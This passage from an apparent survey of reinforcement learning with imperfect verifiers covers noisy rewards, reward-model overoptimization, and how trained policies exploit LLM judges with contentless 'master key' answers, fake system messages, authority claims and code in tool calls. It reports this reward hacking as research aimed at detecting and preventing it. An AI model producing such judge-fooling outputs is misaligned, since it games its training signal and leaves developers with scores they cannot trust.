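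The derivation also holds only if the program decides at random whether to reverse the rewards each time a problem comes up, as in the experiment. If the program had always reversed the rewards on the same 20% of problems, the average over all problems would still be 0.6 times the clean advantage, but training would have pushed the policy to fail on those problems every time they came up.

### Four noise structures

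Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of reversing test results. Each gives any single result a 10% chance of being reversed, but they differ in which results are reversed together. The table gives the scores at the last checkpoint for Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B, another open model of similar size.

| What the program reverses together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
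| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for every rollout in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All of one rollout's results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Noise that varied between rollouts in a group did more harm than noise that affected them all equally. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

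All four structures change a rollout's expected reward to p + (1 − 2p)r, but GRPO normalises the actual rewards in each group. Suppose all 16 programs in a group fail every test. If the whole group is clean or reversed, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. If each program separately has a 10% chance of reversal, there is an 81% chance that at least one is rewarded, and a single rewarded failure gets an advantage of +3.87. Because these reversals are random, their effects cancel out on average, but they make the updates more erratic.

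The experiments don't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse, so they give no reason to favor either precision or recall. To give the two errors different rates, Plesner and colleagues made two separate draws for each group, one to turn all passes into failures and one to turn all failures into passes. If either change happens alone, every program in the group has the same reward and the group is useless for training. If both happen, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates therefore makes almost no difference to what the policy learns.

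### Errors that depend on the response

A judge's mistakes usually depend on what it reads. Two hypothetical judges each accept 1% of wrong answers at the start of training. The first accepts them at random. The second accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in 1% of wrong answers.

The wrong answers that the random judge rewards have nothing in common that the policy could learn to repeat. The other judge rewards every answer that contains the phrase, so training makes the phrase more common. Once half of the policy's wrong answers contain it, the judge accepts half of all wrong answers. The (1 − 2p) formula doesn't apply to this judge because p isn't a fixed probability. It is 1 for wrong answers with the phrase and 0 for the others, and how often the phrase appears depends on the policy.

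Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with each of two real judges in place of the unit tests. Each judge read a program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for the policy trained on real test results. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Training with 40% of groups reversed at random gave a much higher peak, 0.817.

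Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. Plesner and colleagues warn against concluding from this that false positives ruined the smaller judge's policy. They ran each judge once and measured its precision on the outputs of the policy it had trained. Precision falls when fewer outputs are correct, so the low figure could partly be a result of the bad policy. The rising rewards and falling scores were also measured on different problems. Running both judges on the same stored programs would separate the judges' accuracy from the quality of their policies.

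### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a scorer is wrong, the training algorithm can allow for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* describes a scorer by two rates. A wrong answer earns a reward with probability ρ₀, and a correct answer fails to earn one with probability ρ₁. If R* is the true reward, the expected observed reward is

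(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R* + ρ₀

The paper's backward correction solves this equation for R*. It replaces the observed reward R̃ with

R̂ = (R̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and a wrong answer averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0. The method becomes unstable when the two error rates add up to nearly 1, because the denominator is 1 minus their sum and approaches zero.

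The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected answers a weight of ρ₁ − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers, so they don't push the policy either way. It is −0.7 for wrong answers, so training makes them less likely, which necessarily makes correct answers more likely.

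In GRPO, these values have to replace the advantages. If they replaced the rewards instead, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would undo the correction completely.

The paper tested the forward correction on mathematics with a real rule-based checker. A small judge rechecked a random sample of the checker's rejections to estimate ρ₁. The table compares this method's average accuracy on six benchmarks with that of other ways of using a judge.

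| Policy | Before training | Rule alone | Judge alone | Rule, then judge | Rule with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction beat the rule alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The hybrid verifier did worse than the rule for three of the four policies, whereas Huang and colleagues found small gains from some of their hybrids. The two studies used different judges and policies, so we can't tell from them whether a hybrid helps in general, only that adding a judge doesn't guarantee a gain.

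In another test, the false negative rate was 5% for answers in standard formats and 45% for answers in unusual ones. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with either correction raised it above 31%. These results are encouraging because real rules also reject unusual formats more often. But the false positive rate was 20% for every format, so no format made a wrong answer more likely to earn a reward. The test therefore doesn't show that either correction would stop a policy from exploiting a judge.

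### When the reference answers are wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a different source of error, wrong stored answers, which make even a perfect checker give wrong rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Zhu and Kang rechecked those training data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases a rule checker had rejected a correct answer written in a different form.

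Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with only incorrect reference answers scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on clean data, and 8.5% to 10% lower on other competition problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box worked about as well as training with the incorrect answers. When the reference answers were random whole numbers, the model ended up worse than before training.

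Smaller amounts of noise also reduced performance, by about 1.5% when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by more as that share increased. This is consistent with Plesner and colleagues' results at the same rate, since a loss of that size is well within their confidence interval. At higher rates, the two studies' percentages aren't equivalent, because reversing a group rewards all of its failures, while a wrong reference answer rewards only the rollouts that give that particular answer. If few rollouts give it, the policy mostly loses a chance to learn.

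Wrong rewards do more damage when the policy is already inclined to give the wrong answer. In this experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated the wrong answers itself, and its average reward during training was 149% higher on them than on clean data, so training mainly reinforced mistakes the model already made.

Human mistakes in training data also did harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection of questions with matching database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. They then used an execution reward to train five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

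The forward correction didn't reliably help with either mathematics or database queries, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate in the mathematics tests. It applies the same rate to every problem, but when a reference answer is wrong, the correct answer to that problem is marked wrong every time. Four other modified training algorithms also failed to make up for the noise. With half of the mathematics answers wrong, all five methods scored at least 3.1% below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. When reference answers are wrong, fixing the data seems more worthwhile than changing the algorithm.

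### When true quality starts to fall

The experiments above vary how many rewards are wrong, but the harm also depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for scalar reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a large reward model as the true standard of quality and used it to label pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the policies' scores under both the smaller models and the large one.

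They measured how far a policy had moved as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the true score R, relative to its starting value, followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays fixed and the reward model picks the best of n responses, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how much true quality improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. In reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so quality peaks where this is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, quality peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to its starting value at d ≈ 7.4. The smaller reward model's own score can keep rising throughout. The formula doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

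Random error can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Each extra point of reward then brings half a point of true quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the reward but never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it might keep rewarding length well after extra words stopped helping.

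Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true quality held up better. More training data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their analysis, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Collecting more data raises it only slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases log M from 10.3 to 12.6, and the limit by about 11%. The formula closely fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but these experiments selected or reweighted responses instead of using reinforcement learning.

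Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. None of these three papers tested a judge that is given a reference answer.

### Penalising distance or steepness

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty for drifting from the starting point made the policy settle closer to that point, much as stopping training early would, but didn't improve true quality at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

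Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which lets the policy move but discourages it from settling on narrow peaks of the reward. Their idea is that a judge's mistakes often form such peaks. A small change in formatting might raise a wrong answer's score sharply, for example, while its true quality stays the same. If J is the average proxy reward and ∇J is its gradient, the direction and steepness of its increase as the policy's parameters change, training maximises

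J − γ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty on steepness. The mathematical argument assumes that responses vary continuously, which text doesn't, so the case for the method rests mostly on experiments.

The table gives accuracy on grade-school arithmetic for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters and saw the correct answer.

| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
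|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing when the reward came from the judge. When the reward came from the rule, the penalty brought no improvement and lowered the smaller policy's score by about eight points. Keeping a policy near its starting point makes sense if the reward becomes unreliable further away, but it mostly just restricts the policy if the reward stays accurate.

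The penalty's benefit with the judge may come partly from the early-stopping effect that Gao and colleagues describe, because accuracy in the unregularised run peaked early and then fell. But that effect can't explain all of a KL penalty's benefit in every setting. Ackermann and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter chat model against a scalar reward model, and the penalty helped even though they stopped each run early. The model's responses beat the reference responses 44.2% of the time without regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation.

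Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every column and added little time. On one mathematics task, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the rollouts. But it didn't make the judge as good as the rule. The larger policy reached 67.8% with the judge and gradient regularisation, and 72.9% with the rule and no regularisation.

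The policies were small, and the 1.5B arithmetic results appear to come from single runs. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a wrong solution if the reward is high across a broad region instead of at a narrow peak, though they didn't see this happen. A judge that accepts any claim to have checked the answer, however the policy words it, might create such a region.

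## How does a model learn to exploit a judge that checks answers?

A policy starts to exploit a judge when it happens to write a worthless answer, the judge accepts it, and training on that reward makes similar answers more common. The exploits it learns therefore depend on both what the policy tends to write and what the judge accepts. Most experiments have measured only what the judge accepts.

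### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The run collapsed, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the policy was given 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its responses were only the words "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the run was going well.

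The team then tested a range of judges on ten such responses, which they call master keys. Some are a blank space or a single punctuation mark, others are openers such as "Solution" in several languages, and none contains an answer. The judges received each question's reference answer. The table shows how often judges from 2024 and 2025 accepted master keys across five sets of questions, three of them mathematical.

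| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for one key on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions combined fairly low acceptance with good judgement of ordinary answers, but acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of with the response. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH dataset. On open-domain questions,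 acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

The prompt may also explain why the same 72-billion-parameter model accepted just 1.2% of the worthless answers in tests by Huang and colleagues. Their prompt for untuned judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. A developer should therefore test a judge with the exact prompt that training will use.

These results also suggest that a judge isn't always safer when it doesn't reason. Zhao and colleagues told the general chat models to answer YES or NO without an explanation, and some still accepted most of the empty responses. Asking for reasoning first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

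### Training a judge to reject them

To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions step by step and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually restates the task without solving it. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 judged answers that another team had released. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the mixture and called the resulting judges Master-RM. The added sentences didn't include any of the ten master keys.

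The table compares these judges with Multi-sub RM, which the other team built from the same 7B model and 160,000 examples. The accuracy figures come from the standard and hard versions of a public test by Yan and colleagues, which is also called VerifyBench but is unrelated to Li and colleagues' study. The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

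| Judge | Master keys accepted, average | Master keys accepted, highest | Accuracy, standard test | Accuracy, hard test | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% | 0.87 |

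Most of the improvement came with ordinary judge training, although Multi-sub RM also used a different prompt from the untrained model. The 20,000 added sentences then removed most of the remaining false positives, with very little, if any, loss of accuracy. Master-RM-7B scored about half a point below Multi-sub RM on the standard test and almost two points above it on the hard one.

However, Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of scoring errors, lists this as a gap. The test answers were also much like the added sentences. They included no fake system messages or claims to have checked the answer, and Huang and colleagues used both as worthless answers in their probe.

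Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment that did use a repaired judge during GRPO training. With the original judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on the strings that had fooled it prevented every such collapse. But when the experimenters searched for new strings, they found some that the repaired judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the repair works only as long as the policy doesn't find one of them.

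### Counting the rewards a flaw can earn

Tests like these, and Ray's fuzzing of hand-written checkers, show what a scorer accepts. They don't show which flaw a policy will find, because a policy may never write most of the answers in the test. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured both sides and combined them in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = share of rollouts that contain the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

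Multiplying this by the number of rollouts in a training step gives the number of rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues report exposure in this form, and the figures below use the same form.

Suppose a step has 256 rollouts. The policy writes one worthless pattern 4% of the time, and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. The policy writes another pattern 1.2% of the time, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

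256 × 0.04 × 0.61 ≈ 6.2 rewards per step

256 × 0.012 × 0.90 ≈ 2.8 rewards per step

The second pattern would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone, but training reinforces the first more than twice as often.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) had already linked the damage from a flaw to how often the policy triggers it. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the paper added artificial flaws to a checker for arithmetic problems. The loss of accuracy tracked how often responses contained the trigger at the start of training, multiplied by how much higher those responses scored than others. A flaw triggered by the word "python" left the policy with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% after training without an added flaw. Lyu and colleagues instead studied flaws that real judges already had.

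### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy and gave it mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They looked for 14 known kinds of worthless answer, 13 from Huang and colleagues and the reasoning openers from Zhao and colleagues. Before training, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses were of these kinds, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per step.

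The team therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with examples of each pattern. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages, so that each pattern appeared at every percentage regardless of how readily the judges accepted it. This separates the effect of the policy's habits from the effect of the judge's flaws, which might otherwise be correlated.

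Before training, the team measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems and how often each version of the policy wrote that pattern. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with 32 problems and eight rollouts per problem, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. Every ten steps, they used a separate rule, which the policy never saw, to mark 200 new outputs. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.

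### What happened in the 36 main runs

Of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges, three were controls without planted patterns, 12 used easy problems and 21 used hard ones. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns and hard problems, and in none of the others.

In all 12 runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is how often the policy wrote the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The first exploited pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in six runs and the one the policy wrote most often in two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

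Exposure has a smaller advantage on a broader test, predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. Across 24 runs with four of the judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The same comparison was correct 93.7% of the time using only the judge's acceptance rate and 84.7% using only the policy's habits. A developer who can test only the judge would still learn a lot about which patterns are dangerous, but would often get the order wrong.

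Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In these runs, the number of steps before it began was about 280 divided by the exposure, which gives about 45 and 100 steps for the two patterns in the worked example. A likely reason is that exploitation begins once a pattern has earned a certain number of rewards, although that number varied from 234 to 804. Exploitation did not begin within 300 steps for any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

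These experiments included the two judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. In their comparison, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the untuned one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the untuned judge. In training runs with the same three starting policies and the same hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge every time and the untuned judge once. The two judges again had different prompts, which may partly explain the difference in acceptance rates.

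Planting a pattern at a higher rate seemed to make the policy more likely to exploit it. Across the same 24 runs, the policy exploited none of the patterns planted at 0.3%, two of 112 at 1.2% and seven of 112 at 4.0%. This trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

### Why hard problems are riskier

A false positive is worth more when the other rollouts in its group fail. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, the mean reward is q and the sample standard deviation, which Lyu and colleagues use, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of a rewarded rollout is therefore

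A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

The advantage of a rejected rollout is −√(7q/(8(1 − q))). In the first ten steps, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of rollouts on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. The table applies the formulas to these rates and to the two patterns in the worked example.

| Problems | Share accepted | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if rejected | Average for the pattern accepted 61% of the time | Average for the pattern accepted 90% of the time |
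|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | +1.87 | −0.47 | +0.96 | +1.64 |
| Easy | 64% | +0.70 | −1.25 | −0.06 | +0.51 |

A reward counts about 2.7 times as much on the hard problems, and the averages differ even more. On easy problems, the pattern accepted 61% of the time earns slightly less on average than the policy's ordinary responses, so training makes it rarer even though it still earns rewards. In general, training makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average response.

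Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 but didn't spread. The hard and easy problems came from the two source datasets in different proportions, which might have contributed, but the gap in acceptance rates also appeared within one dataset.

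Correct answers also get their largest advantages on hard problems, so removing those problems would slow honest learning too. Lyu and colleagues calculate that even without dividing by the standard deviation, a reward would be worth about twice as much on their hard problems as on their easy ones.

### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before the runs started, because explaining finished runs is easier than predicting new ones. Six of these runs used policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3.0% or 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The team chose each pair so that exposure would favour one pattern while either the judge's acceptance rate or the policy's habits favoured the other. Each pair in the table had two runs.

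| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of rollouts | Accepted | Rewards per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.33–3.37 | Both runs |
| | Unsupported claim to be correct | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.89–1.35 | Neither |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone brace | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.33–4.55 | Both runs |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.24–1.46 | Neither |
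| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported claim to be correct | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.23–3.66 | Both runs |
| | Fake system message | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.43–1.55 | Neither |

Exposure identified the right pattern all six times. Exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, within the predicted windows but always earlier than the central prediction. The windows were wide. For one run, the central prediction was step 82 and the window ran from step 44 to step 153.

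In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, like a fix a developer might add after finding a flaw. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been relying on a different pattern and exploited it as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run. The policy moved to another pattern, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Blocking known flaws one at a time therefore did little to delay exploitation in these runs.

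Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited in three of these four runs, while the judge's acceptance rate didn't predict it in any. In the run it got wrong, exposure favoured a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs, so the pattern's average advantage was close to zero. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that accounts for this by multiplying a pattern's frequency by its average advantage. Across the 24 runs in the broader test, this score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%). It would still have been wrong about the run that exposure mispredicted, because it ranked the pattern that was actually exploited second.

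### Later takeovers

A policy may switch from the first pattern it exploits to another. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs in the table, the other pattern in the pair rose sharply 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and had replaced it by step 300. A later pattern also replaced the first in two main runs and in one run with a blocked pattern. In all six cases, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first.

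This follows from the advantage formula. In the worked example, once the policy writes the first pattern almost every time, the judge accepts about 61% of each group. The first pattern then no longer beats the group average, so its average advantage is zero. The pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an average advantage of about +0.56 whenever the policy writes it. How often the policy writes a pattern matters a great deal early in training, but later the pattern with the higher acceptance rate takes over, provided the policy still writes both. In the one run without a takeover, the policy had stopped writing the rarer pattern.

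So a developer can use exposure to choose which flaw to fix first, but should also fix any pattern with a very high acceptance rate, even if the policy rarely produces it.

### What an audit can catch

The audit takes much less compute than training. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each version of the policy on each set of problems, about 5% of the rollouts in one run. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 responses, its true rate is probably below 0.075%, which would give at most 0.19 rewards per step. The developer should also have the judge mark the policy's ordinary responses, because training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts ordinary responses.

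A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a policy will exploit it. The team measured accuracy for six judges on the policy's own answers, weighting correct and wrong answers equally, and all six scored between 93% and 99%. The discriminative judge xVerify scored 98.5%, accepted each planted pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and wasn't exploited in any run. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge scored 97.9% but failed in all three runs with hard problems.

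Lyu and colleagues also audited two larger judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone brace on 84.7% of problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2%, and almost nothing else. The exposure threshold of 1.92 correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit this judge in all three training runs. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and no other pattern. Neither pattern could have earned even 0.17 rewards per step with the planted policies, so the team didn't train with this judge. The prompts for both judges left out the question, and including it might make their results worse.

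Qwen3.8-27B's result is good, but it covers only one string from each of 14 known families. A policy can find an exploit that nobody has thought to test. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes reinforcement learning with a scorer that used a judge for some parts of tool calls. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into the text of its calls, which led the judge to accept wrong calls. Adding a check on the style of the text stopped this. An audit based on mathematics answers would probably have missed this exploit.

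The experiments also don't show how these patterns arise without planting. The three control runs had no planted patterns and showed no exploitation in 300 steps, yet Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed without planting. That policy was larger and may have reached "Thought Process:" by beginning an ordinary response and stopping early. Contaminated fine-tuning data is another possible source. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Khalifa and colleagues in which 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples contained reward hacking, and two of six models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

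The threshold of 1.92 may not apply to other training set-ups. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 rollouts per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues, so a pattern that appeared at the same rate would be rewarded 32 times as often per step. But each reward would be a smaller part of the update, and Lyu and colleagues didn't vary the batch size. Their 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three policies, all with 1.5 billion parameters.

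*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about predicting when cheating will become common. In 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, policies that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where they cheated in half of their rollouts. Sampling more rollouts per problem could bring that point forward, because a rare cheat is then more likely to appear and, if it is the only rollout rewarded, it gets a larger advantage. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier cheating than many other orders, possibly because this grouped the hard problems at the end, where correct answers were scarce. These results don't contradict those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within the same policy and training set-up.

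Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few small runs and predicts when cheating will dominate a larger one. Its predictions were typically off by 11.3%. Using it to choose the order of problems delayed the point at which cheating dominated by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

The developer still needs an independent check during training, whatever the audit finds. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that even the complete training record does not help detect wrong answers that the scorer has accepted. The correction it proposes needs separate correctness labels for a sample of responses. Lyu and colleagues' hidden rule provided such labels because every problem had a whole-number answer. On tasks where no rule works, people or a different judge would have to provide the labels.

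## What does scoring against a rubric add, and how does it fail?

Many questions in medicine, science and writing have no short answer that can be checked against a reference, so a judge has to decide whether a whole response is good. A rubric splits that decision into smaller ones, each about a single criterion. Policies trained with rubrics have scored higher than policies trained only on a judge's overall mark, but some have also learned to write long responses that meet more criteria and contain more false claims.

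### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used language models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions (GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science). For each question, the model turned the reference answer into a list of criteria, 7.5 on average, that a judge could check one at a time. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a likely mistake that the response should avoid).

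If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 when the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward for a rubric with k criteria is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that avoiding a mistake earns points.

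One question in the medical set is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows shortened criteria applied to two invented responses. One calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, while the other recommends 150 mEq and adds a sentence on the danger of overcorrection.

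| Criterion | Weight | Recommends 780 mEq | Recommends 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | not met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | not met |
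| Explains what the blood values indicate | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Mentions the danger of overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | **0.38** | **0.49** |

The safer response wins narrowly. If the judge credits the dangerous response for showing its steps and overlooks the missing lower dose, that response earns 2.7 of 5.3 points, or 0.51, and wins.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the weighted sum, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, including its labels, and gives the response one mark from 1 to 10. Developers don't have to choose numerical weights, but they can't see which criterion lowered the mark.

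### Gains over a single mark

The table compares policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B in different ways and tested on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. The rubric policies used the version with one overall mark.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Mark given a rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
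| Mark given a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Mark given a rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as showing the judge the reference answer. A rubric written from a reference answer scored about four points higher, so a rubric adds roughly that much for a developer who already has good reference answers.

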